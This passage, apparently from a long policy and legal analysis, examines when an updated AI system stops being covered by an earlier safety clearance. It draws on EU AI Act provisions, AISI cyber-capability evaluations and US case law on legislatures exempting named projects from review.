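Birch's program has to go through a conformity assessment, the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not need a new one. The first assessment can therefore also cover versions of the system that did not exist when it took place.

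Article 3(23), which Osborne Clarke reproduces, defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after the system goes on the market that was "not foreseen or planned" in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Suppose Birch's file says that the company will retrain the program every three months on recent applications and check each version against a fixed limit on the difference in selection rates between men and women. A retrained version that stays within the plan is not a substantial modification. If Birch starts marketing the program as a way to choose which employees to dismiss, and the file did not mention that use, the purpose has changed and the exception does not apply.

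How much protection this gives depends on how specific the plan is. The file in the example sets a test that a new version can fail. A file that mentioned only "periodic model updates" would cover almost any change, and "foreseen" is a weaker word than "specified". The definition also refers to an assessment "carried out by the provider", so the company that writes the plan may also judge it.

Alder cannot use this rule, because its program never had a first assessment in which Alder could plan changes. Any change Alder makes must therefore be judged as a possible "significant" change of design. If regulators interpret that word strictly, Birch will have more freedom to retrain its program than Alder, whose exemption would end with the first large update.

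A provider can avoid the assessment if it concludes, under Article 6(3), that its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and so is not high-risk. The provider must document its reasoning before it sells the system, and national authorities can ask to see it. It must also register the system in an EU database, although the 2026 amendments reduced the information required. As with California's limited duty exemption, no official has to agree beforehand, but the EU rule leaves a public entry for each system, so regulators know which files to ask for.

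### Credit for assessments under other EU laws

Some AI systems fall under several EU safety laws, and the 2026 amendments are meant to limit the duplication. One narrow provision concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. A high-risk AI system that meets those requirements is deemed to comply with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements too, but only to the extent that the provider's formal declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. The AI Act's requirements on bias and accuracy still apply. This form of deemed compliance is fairly safe because the provider has already had to meet comparable requirements.

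The other provision, Article 2(13), gives the European Commission a wider power. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt rules that limit particular AI Act duties for AI in regulated products, where the law on those products already gives equal or better protection. Cobalt mentions medical devices and toys as possible examples. The limits may not reduce the overall level of protection, and the rules must specify:

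- the systems concerned
- the duties that may be limited
- the conditions and scope of the limitation.

That list fills some of the gaps in the Model A clause, though Article 2(13) does not require an end date. Parliament or the Council can block a rule within three months of receiving it, and can extend that period by another three months. They can also revoke the Commission's power, but rules already in force would remain valid.

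Under Article 2(13), the Commission compares two sets of legal requirements, so it does not have to find that any particular device is safe. If the law on medical devices requires equivalent risk management, the AI Act's own risk management requirements can be dropped for the devices concerned. The result depends on how well assessors apply the medical law to software that learns from data, which cannot be determined from the text of the two laws.

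### Models "similarly safe or safer" than an assessed one

Providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, have separate duties under the act, and a voluntary code of practice helps them comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter is meant for the few companies with the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

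The code normally requires independent outside evaluators to test a model. According to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a signatory can skip this if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one whose compliance with the code is already established. The comparison rests partly on whether the two models perform similarly on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). A signatory can also skip the outside evaluation if it cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator.

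The second duty that the code relaxes is to publish summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, which signatories must do where this is needed to reduce risks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exception for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". The rule is prominent enough that METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave it a separate heading in a sample safety framework that developers can adapt.

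This is reasonable for a cheaper or slightly revised version of a model that outsiders have already tested, since a second round of tests would often find little. It is also safer than the pre-training exemption in California's SB 1047, because a model can't be benchmarked before it is trained.

Models with similar scores may behave differently. Two models can do equally well on chemistry questions, yet users may find it much easier to get one of them to help with a weapon. Outside evaluators are well placed to notice this, but the signatory skips their check. Anyone copying the rule could keep a short outside test of the new model's safeguards and waive only the parts that the earlier evaluation had settled.

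The legal effect of the code is also limited. The Commission says that signatories can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code, but under Recital 41 of the 2026 regulation, codes of this kind "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A developer that properly uses the "similarly safe" rule therefore has a good argument that it has complied with the act, but the law does not presume that it has. The European route in Illinois's SB 3444 would have given the code greater legal effect, since it could have shielded a developer from liability even for a model exempted from outside evaluation under this rule.

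### A draft treaty that leaves existing models running

A much stricter proposal also makes generous allowances for existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI substantially smarter than humans. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

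The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from an international technical body and its inspectors, and smaller runs would not need approval. The upper limit is a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the American bills. By mid-2025, training runs for between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 operations.

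Those models could still be used. Many have openly released weights, and the drafters think it infeasible to stop people from running them. They also judged that the models existing as of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much through use alone. Models would be exempt without having to pass a test. The exemption is based on a general judgement about the models of August 2025, but it would cover any model that exists when the treaty comes into force. The drafters recognise this problem, and say that a system able to cause a catastrophe merely by running would require controls on use as well as training.

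Developers could make only limited changes to an exempt model. The draft counts any further training of it as "post-training" and bans post-training runs of more than 10^23 operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, so a single further run could use at most 2 percent of that amount. Under SB 1047, an altered copy became a new model only when the further training reached 25 percent of the original amount.

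Even so, the treaty would not require anyone to approve or monitor runs below its lower threshold of 10^22 operations. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to perform that many. Fine-tuning can start to change how a model behaves with far less computing, as the California committee's comparison suggested. The treaty's limits are meant to stop large gains in capability, and they would do little to stop someone from removing a model's safeguards.

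The draft also limits where existing models can run. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared facility where inspectors could check how people were using the chips. If the technical body could not rule out prohibited training there, the operators would have to switch the chips off. An existing model's exemption therefore depends on continued monitoring of the hardware, a condition that Article 111 of the AI Act does not impose on Alder.

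### Approving a training run without clearing the model

For new training runs above 10^22 operations, Scher and colleagues propose a detailed form of advance approval:

1. Before the run starts, the country concerned reports all the training code and data and an estimate of the computing to be used.
2. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only approved techniques. Both must agree in writing, and either can demand changes.
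3. The technical body approves in advance a set of small modifications that the developer may make during the run. The developer reports any that it uses.
4. The body can monitor the run and ask for copies of the partly trained model. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can pause that run or a whole class of runs.
5. The body can require tests of the finished model.

The third step resembles the EU's rule on planned changes, except that here an outside body decides in advance which changes are acceptable. The steps are in this order because the drafters think nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a new AI will be able to do. Approval therefore covers only the training procedure, and the resulting model can still be evaluated.

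The technical body could also make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Some of these could exceed the 10^24 limit under supervision, and runs between the two thresholds could receive a "presumption of approval". The United States or China could veto any exception. The presumption would apply to a kind of activity, so an official would still see each run's code and data before it began.

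The technical body would use the results of the final tests to judge whether the treaty's limits on training, chips and research needed revising, so a surprising result for one model could tighten the rules for everyone. If delay would pose a security risk, the body's director could change the training thresholds immediately for thirty days, after which the treaty's executive council would have to approve the change. The testing provision covers models produced by declared training runs, including runs that further train older models. It does not cover an existing model that nobody retrains, or one altered only in runs too small to declare.

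## When does an updated AI system stop being the one that was cleared?

Under the June 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, a fine-tuned copy would have become a new model once the further training exceeded 25 percent of the original amount. The test in the FRONTIER Act is a significant change in deployment, and in the EU's Article 111 it is a significant change of design. A pre-clearance needs a similar threshold for when a changed system needs a new review, because developers keep changing a product after it is cleared. A chatbot can keep its name for a year while the company retrains the weights, rewrites the system prompt (standing instructions that the model processes before each user's message), connects new tools and adjusts the filters that block dangerous requests.

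### Name, version, weights or configuration

How much of this a clearance covers depends first on how the clause identifies the system.

| The clause identifies the system by | Still exempt | Outside the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | Any weights, prompts, tools and filters sold under that name | The reviewed weights, if sold under another name |
| Version number | Any change the developer makes without changing the number | Any release with a new number, however minor |
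| Weights | The reviewed weights with any prompt, tools, filters or computing budget | Any retrained copy, however slight the retraining |
| Full configuration | Only the combination that the reviewers tested | Any new prompt, tool, filter or limit |

A product name is a poor way to define an exemption because it can cover a model that shares only its name with the reviewed one, and it excludes the reviewed weights if the company releases them under a second name. A version number is little better, since the developer chooses it.

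Weights are much more exact, since anyone with access to the files can check whether two copies match. But reviewers always test weights in a particular setup, and the setup affects the result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 six long hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the model solved five every time, but it solved the sixth every time only after the testers removed the limit. A clause that named the weights would exempt the model with or without the limit.

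### Two results for Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take humans 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

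Both checkpoints had the same name, so a clause that cleared "Claude Mythos Preview" after the first test would also have covered the second checkpoint. AISI concluded that a notable jump in capability does not always require a new release.

Three successes in ten attempts show that the first checkpoint could carry out this attack, at least on a network with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but ten attempts are too few to show how often it would succeed. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7 to 65 percent with 3 successes in 10, and from 26 to 88 percent with 6. Randomly splitting the nine successes and eleven failures into two groups of ten would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 37 percent of the time.

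So the runs on this one network do not establish that the later checkpoint was better. A second simulation, aimed at industrial control systems, gives some evidence that it was, since the first checkpoint never completed it and the later one did in 3 of 10 attempts. But a failure is weaker evidence than a success, because a model that succeeds once in ten tries on average will still fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time.

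Testers would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 30 percent success rate from a 60 percent one, and AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. With only ten runs of each, whichever side has the burden of proof would probably fail, whether that is a regulator who must show that a capability has increased or a developer who must show that it has not.

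### Added computing and the EU's one-third guideline

Added computing is the easiest change to measure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model in the AI Act's "systemic risk" class, which covers the most advanced models, and a third of 10^23 for any other model. The fraction is only an indicator of the actual test, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

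The guideline is not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission will enforce the act on this reading. The guideline also applies only to downstream companies. The Commission treats a model as the same one whatever its original developer does to it after the main training run starts, before or after release. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm Orrick, identifies this as a change from the draft, under which a developer's own modification could have created a new model. Anthropic could therefore have done any amount of further training between the two Mythos checkpoints without producing a new model in the Commission's sense.

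The EU's broad definition counts every update by the developer as the same model. This makes the EU's rules stricter, because the developer of a systemic-risk model must assess its risks continuously for as long as the model exists, so the duty covers each update. If a legislature used the same definition in a pre-clearance, it would weaken oversight, because the exemption would also cover every later update by the developer.

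The one-third figure would be a poor substitute for a safety test. The European Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but smaller ones may change it too. According to its *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below the threshold, which spares small companies much paperwork. That is a sensible aim for a rule about who must document a model, but it has little to do with whether an old safety finding still holds.

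### One update under four tests

A law could also look for a change of purpose, capability or risk.

Purpose works well as a test for a program with one job, such as Birch's hiring system, but badly for general-purpose models and agents. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by the think tank CERRE, points out that their purpose and risk class are harder to discern. If a developer sells a model for every kind of text, an update can hardly depart from the model's purpose.

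Capability means what testers can get the system to do when they try hard. Risk also depends on who can use the system and what safeguards it has, so risk can rise while capability stays the same, for example when a company removes a filter.

Suppose Model A took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. After the March review, its developer uses another 10^24 operations to teach it to find weaknesses in software. Its success rate on a simulated network attack rises from 30 to 60 percent, and the new rate was measured over hundreds of runs. The developer still sells it as a general assistant and adds a filter that blocks most requests for help with attacks.

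| Test | Is it a new system? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing | No | The extra training is 0.5 percent of the original |
| Purpose | No | It is still a general assistant |
| Capability | Yes | It succeeds twice as often |
| Risk | Disputed | The filter hinders ordinary users, but a thief who copies the weights gets the stronger model without it |

A safety review is about capability and risk, so the tests based on those should count for more than the tests based on computing and purpose. But applying the first two requires testing the updated model, so a developer would have to do part of the review to learn whether a review was required. Computing and purpose are visible in the company's records before anyone runs a test, so they are useful as warnings, although neither would have given one in this example. A better approach is to treat any change to the weights as a warning, then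 run a short test of the capabilities that the original review covered.

One EU procedure avoids the question of whether an updated model is still the same one. A developer whose model takes more than 10^25 operations to train can argue that it presents no systemic risk because it does not match the most advanced models. The developer may do so before training ends, using forecast benchmark results. If the European Commission agrees, the extra duties for systemic-risk models no longer apply. The developer must notify the Commission again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially, or if the information it gave turns out to have been seriously incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

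If the Commission had released Model A partly because of its 30 percent success rate, the update would reopen the case, however little computing it took. The new filter would not help the developer, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a ground for this kind of release. A pre-clearance could work the same way if it listed the findings it depends on, though someone would still have to notice when a finding changed.

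### Ferrario's hospital example

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives a more general account of when an updated system is still the same one. He adapts a theory by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas, who identify a man-made object by its function and the setting in which people design and use it. Ferrario describes an AI system's setting through a "trustworthiness profile", which lists what the system needs to work properly there, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability. A "trustworthiness level" measures how well the system meets those requirements. Ferrario counts an updated system as the same one if its function, profile and level have not changed.

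His example is a program that sorts patients in a hospital emergency department into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease hits older patients hardest, and the new cases no longer resemble the data the program was trained on. For about a month, the provider retrains the program overnight. The provider also adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and a feature that explains each decision by describing what would have changed it. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Clinicians then notice that the explanations for different patients have become too alike to be useful in talks with families. The provider says that accuracy is stable and the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

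On Ferrario's account, the clinicians are probably right. The function has not changed, but the fairness constraints and the explanations altered the profile, and the need for nightly retraining suggests that the level had dropped. It would still be the same system only if the provider had specified these changes in advance, much as Article 43(4) of the AI Act allows, and the level had not dropped despite any loss of accuracy.

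The account explains how a system can become a different one while its headline accuracy stays the same. It also applies to copies in use at the same time. The provider in the example has licensed the program to twelve institutions, and if engineers at each institution adjust their copy, a finding about one copy may not hold for the other eleven.

Ferrario's criterion would need more work before it could serve as a legal test, and Ferrario presents it as a conceptual aid, not a validated procedure. It requires the level to stay the same, so, taken literally, even an update that improves everything creates a new system. A single overall level can also hide trade-offs, such as better results for most patients but worse results for the oldest. For a chatbot with no fixed setting, someone would first have to write the profile. Ferrario recommends that providers describe the intended purpose precisely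 enough for others to test it, including for systems that generate text or images.

### Permitted changes that users cannot see

An update can leave a clearance intact and still mislead the people who rely on the system. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the term in their title, *Update Opacity*, for cases where expert users cannot explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. Suppose a doctor has learned over a year that a triage program underrates chest pain, and corrects for it. If the provider fixes the fault overnight and she keeps correcting, she will overrate chest pain, so her decisions will get worse even though the program has improved.

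Ferrario and Hatherley describe several ways in which users can remain uninformed about updates to an AI system. Nobody may have kept a usable record of the change, or the record may be in technical files that a clinician has no time to open during an emergency. Some records are open to everyone but too technical to help. Announcing every update does not solve this, since people stop reading constant notices. Halting updates does not solve it either, because the program becomes outdated as the patients it has to sort change. Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds, so that a provider tells each group of users about changes large enough to affect how that group should rely on the system.

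Pre-clearance could make the problem worse, because a hospital that sees Model A still listed as meeting section 10 has less reason to suspect that it has changed. So a law should set separate rules for whether an update ends the exemption and whether users must be told about it, since a doctor needs notice of the update even if the regulator doesn't.

### Configuration digests and the security patch

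*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes the strictest rule. A deployer would record the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits, and compute a "configuration digest" from the record. Changing any recorded item would change the digest, and deVadoss would treat every such change as a substantial modification. The approval would then lapse, and a fallback, such as a human doing the work, would take over until the new configuration passed a fresh audit.

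This removes most of the argument over words like "significant" and "foreseen". A regulator can compare two fingerprints in seconds, without relying on the company's opinion of the update. But the comparison covers only what the record contains, as deVadoss acknowledges. His list does not mention safety filters separately, so a regulator would have to add them.

Memory is harder to handle because an agent that keeps notes on its work can behave differently next month even if nobody has updated it. The digest changes with every task if it includes the notes, but without them it stays the same even when the agent's behaviour changes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds the same difficulty in the AI Act, where the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification is unclear for agents. It concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts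 in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the act's requirements.

Each audit has a small chance of passing a bad system, so frequent audits also make it more likely that one will eventually pass. deVadoss simulated 24 successive audits of 400 tasks each, which a company that changed its configuration every two weeks would reach in under a year. When every audit used the same standard, 94 percent of the acceptable versions passed, but at least one unacceptable version passed in 23 percent of the simulated sequences. When the standard became stricter with each audit to prevent this, only 21 percent of the acceptable versions passed. The 23 percent comes from a hard case in which the unacceptable versions failed exactly as often as the limit; when they were clearly worse, almost none passed. The failure rates were invented, so the simulations illustrate the trade-off but don't measure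 it for any real system.

Tying clearance to an exact digest is precise, but it is a bad safety rule because it gives developers a reason to leave security holes open. Suppose someone discovers that a tool connected to Model A lets strangers read users' files. Fixing the tool changes the digest, so the developer loses its clearance. The developer can either fix the tool and take Model A offline until the audit, or leave the hole open and stay cleared.

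Exempting anything labelled a security patch would be too generous, since one release can contain both a repair and a new capability, and a repair can accidentally break a safeguard. The digest is more useful as a record of changes than as an automatic trigger for a new review. The developer could log a new digest with every change and install an urgent repair at once, provided the repair doesn't change the weights and the developer promptly repeats any tests it might affect. This allowance would not cover retrained weights, because the two versions of Mythos Preview may have differed by a change of that kind.

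## Can a legislature declare that a named system has met a review requirement?

The US Congress can almost certainly declare that a named system has met a review requirement, as long as it changes the law and does not tell a judge how to decide a case under the old one. A state legislature can do the same for requirements under state law, but some state constitutions restrict laws that favour one company. In the European Union, a national parliament generally cannot excuse anyone from a review that EU law requires. No court appears to have ruled on such a clause for an AI system, so the conclusions below about the Model A clause are inferences from cases about forests, telescopes, pipelines and airports.

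### The spotted owl compromise

In the late 1980s, environmental groups brought two lawsuits against logging in old forests of the Pacific Northwest, the home of the northern spotted owl. They relied on five federal statutes, and in one case a judge blocked 163 planned timber sales. Congress responded with a spending law for 1990 that banned logging in some areas and ordered the government to offer set amounts of timber from the region. The law also declared that managing the forests under the new bans was "adequate consideration for the purpose of meeting the statutory requirements" behind the two lawsuits, which it identified by name and case number.

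The groups argued that Congress had itself decided their lawsuits. Article III of the Constitution gives judicial power to the courts, and in *United States v. Klein* (1872) the Supreme Court had struck down a law that dictated how courts should decide a case. A federal appeals court agreed with the groups.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992), which FindLaw reproduces. Justice Thomas used as an example one of the five statutes, which makes it unlawful to "kill" or "take" a migratory bird. Before the compromise, a judge had to decide whether a timber sale would kill or take an owl. Afterwards, the government could also comply by following the new logging bans, even if owls died. Judges still had to decide whether each sale followed the bans, so Congress had given the courts a new rule and left them to apply it.

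The groups also objected that Congress had not amended the five statutes, but had only deemed compliance with the new rules to meet the old ones. The Court saw no difference, because a specific law qualifies a general one. It also did not matter that Congress had named the two lawsuits, since the names only identified which legal requirements it meant.

The phrase "deemed to meet" therefore does not by itself create a constitutional problem. But *Robertson* does not fully cover the Model A clause. The compromise replaced one set of environmental rules with another, partly stricter, set, and it expired after a year except for timber already sold under it. The Model A clause puts nothing in place of section 10 and leaves a judge to decide only whether a system is Model A, version 3. The Court also declined to rule on the advocacy group Public Citizen's argument that a new law is invalid if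 it applies to little beyond the pending cases.

In *Ancient Forests and the Supreme Court*, Blumm called the result "mostly puzzling and potentially unsettling" and described it as a blank cheque for riders, the unrelated provisions that legislators attach to spending bills. The same practical worry applies to AI, because a sponsor could add the one-sentence Model A clause to a budget that has to pass, where few members would ask to see the March report.

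### Three telescopes on Mount Graham

A dispute over an observatory in Arizona is a closer match. In 1988 a university wanted to build telescopes on Mount Graham, in a national forest that was home to an endangered red squirrel. According to a later ruling in the Environmental Law Reporter (1996), while the university was still dealing with two agencies about the environmental reviews, Congress chose one of the Forest Service's options for the site and directed the Secretary of Agriculture to approve it.

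*Mount Graham Coalition v. Thomas* quotes Congress's declaration that the requirement to study environmental effects "shall be deemed to have been satisfied" for the first three telescopes and their access road. Congress limited the site to 24 acres within an area shown on a map dated 28 July 1988. It also deemed the endangered-species requirements satisfied for this first phase, as *Mt. Graham Red Squirrel v. Espy* recounts, and allowed four more telescopes later if the project met certain conditions.

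Like the Model A clause, this law exempted one identified thing and supplied no substitute standard. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the law did not violate the separation of powers (*Apache Survival Coalition v. United States*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1994). The timing may have helped. Maddalena points out that nobody had sued when Congress passed the telescope law, whereas the timber compromise was aimed at two pending lawsuits.

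The Forest Service later agreed to a different location for one large telescope. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit held that the new location needed the ordinary reviews, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Mount Graham Coalition v. Thomas* (1995). Congress then extended the exemption to the new location. The court upheld that law too, although a lower court had already forbidden construction there without the reviews. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Mount Graham Coalition v. Thomas* (1996) explains that Congress had changed what the law required from then on and had not overturned a final judgment about the past.

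If a developer retrained Model A, version 3, a court could treat the retrained model like the relocated telescope and require a section 10 review. The developer could then ask the legislature for a second clause, which would be as valid as the first. Courts can keep an exemption from expanding by accident if they read it strictly, but they cannot stop the legislature from expanding it deliberately.

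### Pipelines approved by statute

Congress had used the same approach in the Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act of 1973, after environmental lawsuits delayed an oil pipeline across Alaska. It directed officials to issue the pipeline's permits "without further action under the National Environmental Policy Act", the law that requires environmental impact studies. It also barred most lawsuits over the permits and gave opponents sixty days to bring the rest.

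The 1973 exemption covered the pipeline as described in the Interior Department's final impact statement, so Congress was accepting a finished review of a defined project. The tighter version of the Model A clause similarly exempts only the weights identified in the March report.

Fifty years later Congress went further for the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which carries natural gas about 300 miles from West Virginia to Virginia. The Fourth Circuit's *Appalachian Voices v. United States Department of the Interior* (2023) recounts that this federal appeals court had set aside several approvals for the pipeline because agencies had not complied with the relevant statutes. More challenges were pending in June 2023, when the company put the project at roughly 94 percent complete. Congress then added section 324 to a law whose main purpose was to suspend the federal debt limit. The section had four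 parts:

- Congress ratified every existing federal approval needed for construction and initial operation, and ordered the agencies to keep them in force.
- No court could review such an approval, even one that an agency had yet to issue or that opponents were already challenging.
- Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, could hear a claim that section 324 was itself invalid or that an agency had exceeded it.
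- The section overrode any other law, regulation or court decision inconsistent with the approvals.

In July 2023 the Fourth Circuit suspended the approvals while it considered the case. The opponents' brief to the Supreme Court, *Opposition to Application to Vacate Stay* (2023), argued that Congress had compelled results under old law and manipulated the courts' jurisdiction. The Supreme Court lifted the suspensions on 27 July without giving reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mountain Valley Pipeline Litigation Tests Congress's Power to Limit Federal Court Jurisdiction* (2023). Two weeks later the Fourth Circuit dismissed the challenges.

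The judges gave two grounds. First, Congress had ratified the approvals regardless of the environmental laws, so the question of whether the agencies had followed those laws was moot. Second, Congress had removed the court's power to review the approvals. On the first ground, the Fourth Circuit cited several similar rulings, including a 2001 decision upholding a law that ordered construction of the World War II Memorial in Washington.

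The decision is weaker support for the Model A clause than it first appears. The judges wrote that ratification is within Congress's power, but they also held that only the D.C. Circuit could hear the argument that section 324 is unconstitutional, so they could hardly settle that question themselves. Judge Gregory agreed with the outcome but called the section "a blueprint for the construction of a natural gas pipeline by legislative fiat".

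Even this broad exemption had limits. At the hearing, the company's lawyer accepted that opponents could challenge a new branch of the pipeline that the original approvals did not cover. The government's lawyer accepted that a court could hear a case about a leak or an explosion.

The company's planned extension into North Carolina, called Southgate, went through the ordinary process. Its opponents have mostly lost, but courts heard their challenges and ruled on the evidence. The federal energy regulator extended the construction deadline in 2023 without repeating its environmental analysis. The D.C. Circuit upheld that choice in *Appalachian Voices v. FERC* (2025) because the opponents had not shown a significant change in circumstances, and noted that the regulator may revisit findings that have become "stale or out of date". Bloomberg Law's *Mountain Valley Pipeline Permits Remain Intact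 During Challenge* (2026) reports that the Fourth Circuit has since considered challenges to two states' water permits for Southgate and refused to suspend the permits in the meantime.

The Model A clause does only what the first part of section 324 did. A customer or a state attorney general could still argue in court that the system on sale is not the one the clause names, or that a duty outside section 10 applies to it. A developer that wanted complete protection would also ask for a ban on lawsuits. Legislators should be much more reluctant to grant that, since a lawsuit is one of the few ways to find out that a company has applied its exemption to a different model.

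### Bank Markazi, Patchak and pending lawsuits

The Supreme Court has twice reviewed laws that Congress wrote for a single dispute. In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), the law made assets of Iran's central bank available to people who had won judgments against Iran over terrorist attacks. Congress identified the assets by the docket number of one lawsuit. The Court upheld the law even though it applied to only one case. As the Fourth Circuit explains the ruling, Congress may not tell courts how existing law applies to particular facts, but it may create new law that they must apply even to a pending case. The ruling largely defeats the argument Public Citizen made in *Robertson*.

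*Patchak v. Zinke* (2018) is less clear. A landowner had sued over the Interior Department's decision to hold a piece of land in trust for a Native American tribe. While the case was pending, Congress ratified the decision and barred lawsuits relating to the land. The Court upheld the bar by six votes to three, but no single line of reasoning had a majority:

| Justices | View of the bar on lawsuits |
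|---|---|
| Thomas, Breyer, Alito, Kagan | Valid, because removing a court's jurisdiction changes the law |
| Ginsburg, Sotomayor | Valid, because Congress had restored the government's immunity from lawsuits |
| Roberts, Kennedy, Gorsuch | Invalid, because Congress had dictated the result of a pending case |

So it remains uncertain how far Congress can go in ending a particular lawsuit just by barring courts from hearing it. Ratification has stronger support. The landowner did not dispute that part of the law, and the Fourth Circuit counted four justices, Breyer and the three dissenters, who seemed to accept it.

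A legislature can avoid most of this trouble through drafting and timing. "Section 10 does not apply to these weights until 2029" plainly changes the law. "The legislature finds that Model A's March review was adequate under section 10" looks more like a ruling under existing law, and would be risky if someone were already suing over that review. "Shall be deemed to meet section 10" falls between the two, but the timber and telescope cases suggest courts would treat it as a change in the law. If the legislature acts before anyone sues, as Congress did for Mount Graham, it has no pending case to interfere with.

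Article III constrains only Congress. A clause passed in Illinois or California would have to comply with the separation of powers in that state's constitution.

### Punishment and favouritism

The Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing a bill of attainder, which is a law that punishes an identified person or group without a trial. People sometimes raise this objection to any law that names a company. It does not apply to the Model A clause, because an exemption is a benefit. The developer of Model B, a rival system, could not raise it successfully either, because having to undergo the same review as everyone else is not a punishment.

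A law that banned Model A by name would raise a real bill of attainder question, but it might still survive. Congress passed a statute that named Kaspersky, a Russian security company, and barred federal agencies from using its products. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit held that the statute was not a bill of attainder, because Congress was protecting government networks from a future risk.

Model B's developer could argue instead that the clause denies it the equal protection of the laws. Illinois regulated the sale of money orders but exempted those of American Express by name, and the Supreme Court struck down the exemption in *Morey v. Doud* (1957). The Court overruled that decision in *New Orleans v. Dukes* (1976), when it upheld a ban on pushcart food sellers in the French Quarter that exempted the two sellers who had worked there for at least eight years. For ordinary economic regulation,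 the Court now asks only whether the legislature could have had a rational reason for the distinction.

An earlier safety review is a rational reason to exempt Model A from another one. The clause would be harder to defend if Model B had passed the same review in the same month, or if nobody had reviewed Model A at all. Even then, a court might uphold it, because the test lets legislatures address a problem one step at a time.

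### State bans on special laws

Many state constitutions have a stricter rule on paper. Illinois forbids a special law "when a general law is or can be made applicable" and leaves that question to the courts. California's constitution likewise invalidates a special statute if a general one can be made applicable. Congress faces no such ban and has legislated for single products, including the Boeing 737 MAX.

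The Model A clause seems easy to challenge under this rule, because a general version is simple to write: "Any model that has passed an independent review of the matters in section 10(a) within the past year is deemed to meet section 10(a)." That version would cover Model A, Model B and any other model with the same evidence.

Courts in both states apply these bans less strictly than the wording suggests. Illinois judges use much the same test as for equal protection, and California judges usually accept a special law if there is a rational basis for singling out its subject. But in *Best v. Taylor Machine Works* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court relied on the state's ban to strike down a cap on damages for pain and suffering. A named exemption in Illinois would therefore face a modest but real risk of being overturned in court, and the risk would be greater if the legislature had refused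 to include a competitor with equally good test results.

The two state bills described earlier, California's SB 1047 and Illinois's SB 3444, avoid the problem by setting conditions that any developer could try to meet. Another advantage of a general rule is that the legislature has to write down what made the March review good enough.

### Two Belgian airports

In 2008 the parliament of Wallonia, a region of Belgium, ratified permits for work at two airports and on a railway line. Local residents were already challenging them in Belgium's highest administrative court. The ratification turned the permits into legislation, which that court has no power to annul. The residents could go only to the Constitutional Court, which would hear a narrower range of arguments. Section 324 later prevented the Fourth Circuit from hearing challenges in a similar way, but unlike Congress, the Walloon parliament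 was bound by EU law.

The EU directive in force at the time of *Boxus v Région wallonne* (2011) required an environmental assessment of large projects. It exempted projects "the details of which are adopted by a specific act of national legislation", on the assumption that the legislative process would achieve the directive's aims. In its judgment, the European Court of Justice set two conditions for using this exemption.

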